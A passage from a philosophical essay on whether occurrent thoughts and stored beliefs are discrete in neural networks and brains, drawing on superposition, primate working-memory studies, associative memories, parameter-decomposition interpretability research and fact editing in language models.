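Two equal alternatives give a score of 2, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. With their probabilities scaled to add up to 1, the four answers to the addition problem give about 3.3. But the score measures only how spread out the weights are, so someone with no idea how a coin will land gets 2, the same as someone working through both outcomes in detail. The paper has to exclude questions with no evidence about any candidate, because equal weights would otherwise make ignorance look like the greatest possible superposition.

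A better way to tell the cases apart is to ask what each alternative leads to. Clouseau might reason that if the butler is guilty, the knife is in the pantry, and if the cook is guilty, it is in the kitchen. He then has two lines of thought, because each suspect leads him to a different conclusion. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, B leads to D while C leads to E in the same step. Removing B from the thought would prevent D but not E, so by this test the vector contains several contents. In QwQ-32B, the lower-weighted token in a blend usually had no lasting effect, so it is hard to identify a second thought.

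In the graph example, "B can be reached" and "C can be reached" are both true, so the vector can represent them together rather than as alternatives, just as the rain network represents rain and darkness. If the same vector instead represents guesses about the next place on the correct route, at most one of them may be right. Whether the sum B + C means "and" or "or" depends on how the network uses it. Zhu and colleagues' trained model may use it in both ways, since it keeps all the places reached but gives more weight to the correct route.

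Some methods clearly combine contents with "and". *SuperThoughts* (2026) adds the vectors of two consecutive tokens in a chain of thought to make one input, then has the model predict the next two tokens separately. Both tokens belong to the same text, one after the other, so the sum doesn't represent uncertainty about which one is correct. The tokens may not be two separate thoughts, though, because a single sentence usually takes several tokens.

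### Selective cells and shared ones

The 1990 argument was about human minds, so it matters whether brains also add contents together. Bowers and colleagues suggested in 2014 that some neurons may respond very selectively because the brain needs to hold several things at once. They trained a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself, to hold several words at once on the same units. The network developed units that each responded to one letter or word, and it developed more of them when it had to hold more words. This is the localist solution in Gaskell's comparison. If brains use it too, the thoughts in a brain would have separate vehicles.

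A brain can also store several items separately in the same neurons. In *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2022) recorded thousands of neurons while monkeys remembered a sequence of three locations, chosen from six arranged in a hexagon. After a delay, the monkeys had to look at the locations in the same order. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes the activity during the delay as divided into three nearly perpendicular planes, one each for the first, second and third location. The six possible locations formed a hexagon within each plane.

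A position in a plane takes two numbers, so six numbers can describe the whole remembered sequence. If the planes were exactly perpendicular, changing the second target would move the activity only within the second plane, and readouts of the other two locations would stay the same. Xie and colleagues found that each plane involved large groups of neurons that overlapped with those for the other planes. The items are therefore superposed in van Gelder's sense, though this doesn't require more contents than dimensions. The same planes also worked for sequences that weren't used to find them.

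This is good evidence that part of a primate brain can hold several separable contents at once, but it is less clear that they are separate thoughts. "First here, then there, then there" could be one thought with three parts, and William James would have said that a monkey must think of the targets together to think of them as a sequence. The contents are also locations, which aren't true or false until something relates them to a task. The separation may not be perfect either, since *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* cites evidence that planes of this kind, though active simultaneously, aren't independent of one another.

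Two later studies connect these planes to behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible control of sequence working memory in the macaque frontal cortex*, had monkeys rearrange remembered sequences and found that activity in the planes predicted what the animals did on single trials. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, linked rhythms in the same part of the brain to particular planes. This link, which may help to put each new item in its place in the order, was disrupted when the monkeys made mistakes. Both results suggest that the brain uses this arrangement, though they are less direct evidence than removing one item and watching the behaviour change.

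One brain area can also hold contents that serve different purposes. Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, found one subspace for remembering a target and another for preparing a movement, with little dependence between them. This resembles the difference between two attitudes, remembering where something was and intending to look there.

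Other experiments come closer to Clouseau's case. A monkey remembers two items, and a cue then indicates which one it will need. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* describes earlier recordings in which the two items were represented on perpendicular axes before the cue. After the cue, the brain moved the chosen item into the same subspace, whichever of the two it was. Later stages could then respond to the chosen item by reading only that subspace. The paper's artificial network learned the same arrangement, but only when the cue was completely reliable.

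If human working memory is similar, a person could have two things in mind and act on only one of them, even if both involve the same neurons. But in these experiments the cue comes from outside, and the items are simple visual ones. Clouseau gets no outside cue to use the train, and his thought about it is a whole proposition.

### Neurons that take turns

Brains might also handle several contents by switching between them. Caruso, Mohl and colleagues (2018), in *Single neurons may encode simultaneous stimuli by switching between activity patterns*, played monkeys one or two sounds and rewarded them for looking towards each source. When there were two sounds, they came from 30 degrees apart, and the monkeys located both correctly on roughly three quarters of trials. The researchers recorded from the inferior colliculus, an early stage of hearing where many neurons respond to sounds from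 a wide range of directions.

When both sounds played, a neuron's average firing rate was usually between its rates for the two sounds alone. The neuron could have blended the two responses on every trial or switched between them from trial to trial, and only data from individual trials can distinguish these. If a neuron fires 10 times for one sound and 30 times for the other, an average of 20 could mean that it fired about 20 times on every trial, or 10 times on half the trials and 30 on the rest.

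Caruso and colleagues compared these possibilities in 363 cases, each a neuron's responses to a particular pair of sounds. In 72 cases the data favoured one explanation with more than 95 per cent probability. Of these, 50 (69 per cent) were mixtures, in which the neuron responded as if to one sound on some trials and to the other on the rest. Another 18 had intermediate firing rates, which could come from real averaging or from switching within a trial, and a further analysis found signs of such switching in some of them. The clear cases were only about a fifth of the total, so the 69 per cent figure doesn't mean that most neurons there switch.

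Similar switching occurs in vision. *Neurons in Primate Visual Cortex Alternate between Responses to Multiple Stimuli* reports it in an area that processes motion, and *Multiple objects evoke fluctuating responses in several regions of the visual pathway* lists evidence from several other areas, including one that responds to faces. Switching may therefore be a common way for the brain to handle multiple objects.

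The brain could represent both sounds at once even though single neurons switch between them, because some neurons could respond to the first sound while others respond to the second. If all the neurons switched together, the brain would represent the sounds in rapid succession, which is closer to Geach's idea of thoughts that follow one another. Caruso and colleagues found that the fluctuations of pairs of neurons were correlated, and that in one monkey these fluctuations predicted which sound the animal would look towards first. These results show some coordination, but they don't establish that the whole population follows one sound at a time.

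Hearing two sounds is also very different from having two thoughts. If thoughts did alternate in this way, whether Clouseau had both in mind at once would depend on how long a moment is. There might be activity only for the train during a tenth of a second, but activity for both the train and the hotel over a full second. People who say they have two things on their mind aren't making a claim about intervals that short. Clouseau could still reason from the thought about the train and not the one about the hotel, as long as the process that led to his conclusion responded to the activity for the train and not to that for the hotel.

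## What remains of the contrast between activations and weights

If one activation vector can carry both of Clouseau's thoughts, activations are more like weights than either side of the 1990 debate supposed. Activations and weights are both lists of numbers in which many contents share the same entries. Writing each as a sum shows more clearly how similar they are.

### Two sums

An activation vector adds up the directions $w_i$ of the features that are active now, each multiplied by its strength $f_i$:

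$$h = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} f_i\,w_i$$

The simplest comparable model of weights is a linear associative memory. It stores pairs of vectors, so that a cue $u_i$ calls up an answer $v_i$. Its weights are

$$W = \sum_{i\ \text{stored}} v_i u_i^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a grid of numbers that comes from multiplying every entry of $v_i$ by every entry of $u_i$. To recall something, the network multiplies $W$ by a cue. If all the cues have length one, the result is

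$$W u_k = v_k + \sum_{i \neq k} v_i\,(u_i \cdot u_k)$$

This is the right answer plus some of every other stored answer, each in proportion to how much its cue overlaps with the cue in use.

Suppose a memory stores three facts: the hotel is closed, the station is empty and the train is late. The cues are (0.6, 0.8) for the hotel, (1, 0) for the station and (0.8, −0.6) for the train. The answers are perpendicular directions across three other units, and none of their entries is zero. The memory has only six weights, and each helps store at least two of the facts.

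| Cue | Amount of "closed" | Amount of "empty" | Amount of "late" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Station | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Train | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

When only the hotel is active on the two cue units, the station adds nothing to their activations, but a linear readout for the station still gives 0.6 because the two directions overlap. This misreading affects the memory's output, because the station term computes the same dot product and adds 0.6 times "empty". Recall performs a linear readout for every stored fact, including those that were not cued.

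With random directions, the typical error in reading one of 200 active features on 4,096 units was 0.22. The same rule applies to the memory if stored pairs replace active features and weights replace units. A memory connecting 4,096 units to another 4,096 has nearly 17 million weights, so with a million stored pairs its typical error is 0.24. These are calculations for an idealised memory, not measurements of a language model.

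The outputs are very different, though. In that memory, the right answer has length 1, while the interference from the other answers has a length of about 16. A later unit can still read the right answer fairly well, since little of the interference lies along the answer's direction. But most of the memory's output comes from facts the cue wasn't about. In the activation vector, a million possible features could share the units, and the 999,800 inactive ones would contribute nothing.

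### Whether all stored information is active

In a conventional computer, a conclusion the machine could derive but hasn't yet written down has no effect on what it does. O'Brien and Opie argue that networks are different, because the weights that store a network's information also process its inputs. They conclude that everything a network has stored is, in a real sense, "causally active" whenever the network responds. Their theory of consciousness needs something like this, because it has to explain how unconscious information can guide behaviour without becoming an activation pattern.

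Taken strictly, the claim is false of the three-fact memory. Given the hotel cue, the memory produces the same output whether or not it has stored the fact about the train. The weights that store that fact do carry signals, but the two cue units' contributions to the train term, 0.8 × 0.6 and −0.6 × 0.8, cancel. O'Brien and Opie are right that the same weights do the storing and the processing, but it doesn't follow that every stored content affects every response.

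A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Cues in a large memory are rarely exactly perpendicular, so most stored pairs contribute a little to most responses. Learning a new fact also changes some responses more than others. Adding a fourth fact with the cue (0, 1) changes the response to the hotel cue by 0.8 times the new answer, but doesn't change the response to the station cue.

Thresholds can remove the small contributions. Suppose each stored fact passes on only the part of its readout above 0.7. The hotel cue then retrieves only "closed", at reduced strength, but the station cue still retrieves a little of "late" along with "empty". Feed-forward parts of transformers may work roughly like this. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) discusses a proposal by Geva and colleagues that these parts contain keys, which detect patterns in the input, and values, which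 the keys retrieve.

### Which differences matter

Activations and weights still differ in at least three ways.

| | Activations | Weights | Bearing on discreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One episode of processing | Until further training | None |
| Number of contents | Those active now | Everything the network has learned | Indirect, through crowding |
| Contents not in use | Absent, so they add nothing | Still stored, so they may affect the response | Direct |

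How long a pattern lasts was central to the dispute about whether patterns could be beliefs, but it doesn't affect whether contents are separate. A message written in wet sand divides into words as clearly as one carved in stone. The number of contents matters only relative to the space available, and weights usually have far more space.

The third difference does affect whether one content can act without another. An inactive feature can't influence the result, but a stored fact does unless its cue is perpendicular to the current one or something later removes its contribution. Clouseau's belief about the hotel could therefore interfere with his reasoning about the train without coming to mind. But this is no reason to think that stored beliefs always interfere, or that they interfere more than his other current thoughts do.

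Weights also raise the problem of determinate division. The six weights in the example are the sum of three outer products, but they are also exactly the sum of two, one for each cue unit. We therefore can't tell from the weights alone that the memory stores three facts. As with activations, something besides the weights has to favour one division over the others.

### Dividing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose that the further fact is which parts of its weights a network needs for which inputs. They contend that if a network stores the knowledge that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, one vector in the space of all the network's parameters implements that knowledge, even if the mechanism involves neurons in several layers. Removing this vector should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.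 Ramsey and colleagues had denied that it made sense to ask whether Network A used a particular stored fact for a given input.

The method, called parameter decomposition, looks for parts that add up to the original weights. It aims to use as few parts as possible for any one input and to make each part as simple as possible. During training, the method estimates how much each part contributed to an output, keeps the parts that contributed most, and adjusts them until they reproduce the output by themselves.

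Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In two versions of the toy model of superposition, one with five features on two units and one with forty on ten, they recovered a part for each feature. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 7 to 11 per cent too short. Standard matrix methods couldn't have found them, because they find no more parts than the smaller dimension of the matrix.

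Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions, one for each input. The method found a part for each function, and removing half of the unrelated parts usually changed the output only slightly. Some parts also contributed slightly to a second function. This was more common when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, so that a single function could span both.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs by using single outer products, like the terms in the associative memory, as the basic parts. A small auxiliary network predicts how far each part can be removed for a given input, and training tests these predictions by removing parts by random amounts. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. It scores each part's importance on a continuous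 scale from 0 to 1.

### From toy networks to a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a further version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They required the unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Otherwise, two parts with opposite effects could both look unnecessary, because removing both changes nothing, even though removing only one changes the output. Their training procedure therefore searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

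The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, but only 205 on average at each position in a text, or 2.1 per cent. Many had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to newlines. A pair of parts directed attention to recent tokens across several attention heads, so the division didn't simply follow the model's architecture. It didn't simply follow the number of parts available either. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased that number eightfold, the number in use hardly changed, whereas activation-based dictionaries on the same model kept adding features.

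O'Brien and Opie's claim looks much too strong if about 98 per cent of the parts are unnecessary at a given position, though unnecessary parts can still have small effects. These effects mostly cancel, like random interference between features, but removing only the parts that lower a readout could raise it a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an unrestricted search could exploit noise in this way, and they accept that idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output.

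Bushnaq and colleagues tested how much damage such a search for harmful removals could do to the language model. After 20 steps, the model's predictions had diverged noticeably from the original ones, by 0.83 on a scale where 0 means identical. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, and the predictions bore little relation to the original ones. This needn't count against the decomposition, since the worst combination of removals may never arise in normal use. But they think a better decomposition would resist such attacks for longer.

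The decomposition also reconstructed the original model imperfectly. With only the parts whose importance was above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12 per cent of its training. Some of the original model's behaviour must therefore depend on weights that the decomposition classed as unnecessary.

Agreement between runs was weak too. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each outer product from one run with the most similar one from another. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and untrained parts scored 0.01. Some activation-based methods scored as high as 0.81 on the same model, but those scores were for single directions, which are easier to match than whole outer products. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful ways to divide the weights instead of one correct set of mechanisms. In an Alignment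 Forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter raises the more basic doubt that transformers may not be sparse enough to divide neatly, but wouldn't be surprised if small ones had satisfying sparse explanations.

The choice of method also matters. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a rival approach that looks for sparsely active directions by reconstructing gradients rather than the weights themselves. Gradients measure how small changes to the weights would change the output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that the network uses on a chosen set of texts. This saves computing power but leaves open how those mechanisms fit into a division of the whole network.

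*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) connects the two kinds of decomposition by describing each part of the weights in terms of the activation features it reads and writes. For example, the hotel term in the associative memory reads "hotel" and writes "closed". This should make the parts easier to interpret, and it gives researchers another reason to prefer one division of the weights over another. However, sparse autoencoders make several kinds of mistake in listing features, and these could carry over into the list of mechanisms.

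### Tacit knowledge and edited facts

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge of facts, in a sense that Martin Davies defined for networks. The system needn't store the fact as a sentence, but a single mechanism must explain all its responses that depend on the fact. For example, if a network completes many sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris", one "causal common factor" should account for all of these completions. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers without knowing the fact in this sense.

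Davies thought that distributed networks couldn't meet this condition, because a word's pattern in them changes with context, as in Smolensky's coffee example. Budding replies that similar patterns are enough if they lead to the same processing. Language models place words with related meanings close together in activation space, which makes Budding's reply plausible.

Her main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues' experiments with GPT-J, an early large language model. They corrupted the model's activations and then restored them selectively to find which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to feed-forward parts in the middle layers. They then edited the weights there to change particular facts in the model's output. After an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the output also put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Edits usually carried over to paraphrases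 and left most unrelated facts unchanged.

The associative memory shows why this is weaker evidence of separate storage than it seems. To replace the answer to the cue $u_k$ with $v_{\text{new}}$, one can add a single outer product to the weights:

$$W' = W + (v_{\text{new}} - W u_k)\,u_k^{\top}$$

When the cue $u_k$ has length one, the new weights always give $v_{\text{new}}$ for it, even if $W$ was a random grid that stored no facts. The edit also changes the response to any other cue in proportion to its overlap with $u_k$. In the three-fact memory, changing the hotel from closed to open would shift the answer for the station by 0.6 of that change and leave the answer for the train unchanged.

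Meng and colleagues' more elaborate method also changes a weight matrix by one outer product, so the edit can create a separate item where none existed. The edit carries over to paraphrases, which is good evidence that different sentences about the tower produce similar activations. That may well satisfy Davies's condition, since all those sentences then pass through the same mechanism. But this carryover doesn't show that the original fact had its own part of the weights.

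Budding describes a result by Hase and colleagues that fits this reading. They found that editing elsewhere worked about as well as editing where the tracing method had located the fact. She takes this as reason to doubt that tracing reliably finds the common factor, and adds that a fact may be spread over several layers. She also warns that superposition may blur the boundaries between factors, so that an edit changes facts it wasn't meant to. She calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

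### Both discrete, neither, or a difference of degree

Activations and weights may both be discrete, and researchers may only need better ways to divide them. The toy networks show that this can happen. Their weights had parts with separate jobs even though the parts shared neurons, just as features can be separate while sharing units. In language models, though, different runs produce different decompositions of both activations and weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't assume that better methods will remove these differences.

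The opposite conclusion, that neither activations nor weights are discrete, is hard to reconcile with experiments that remove parts of a model. Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from a model's activations and left most of its abilities intact. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the great majority of a language model's parts at each position, and it still produced mostly sensible text. If every content depended closely on all the others, both interventions should have done far more damage.

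A difference of degree between activations and weights fits the evidence best, but activations don't always keep contents more separate. A memory stored in weights recalls every fact without interference if its cues are all perpendicular, and one fact can be removed without changing the rest. In activations, three features at 120 degrees to one another on two units can cancel completely. How separate two contents are depends on how crowded they are, how much their directions overlap and what later units do with them. These factors vary within activations and within weights, as well as between them.

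Beliefs share weights and occurrent thoughts share units, so it is hard to use sharing as a reason to deny that beliefs are discrete while still holding that occurrent thoughts are. Recovering discrete features from activations wouldn't by itself show that stored beliefs are discrete, because the weights might divide less cleanly or along different lines.

The evidence for parts that correspond to propositions is also less advanced for weights than for activations. Feng and colleagues read simple propositions about who lives where from activations. The parts of the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues describe do things such as detect newlines or complete emoticons, so they are closer to skills than to beliefs. Such a part could be separate, lasting and effective without storing anything true or false. A stored counterpart of "the sky is blue" would have to affect the model's answers to the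 many questions that depend on that fact, and researchers would have to be able to remove it without disturbing the model's other information about the sky.
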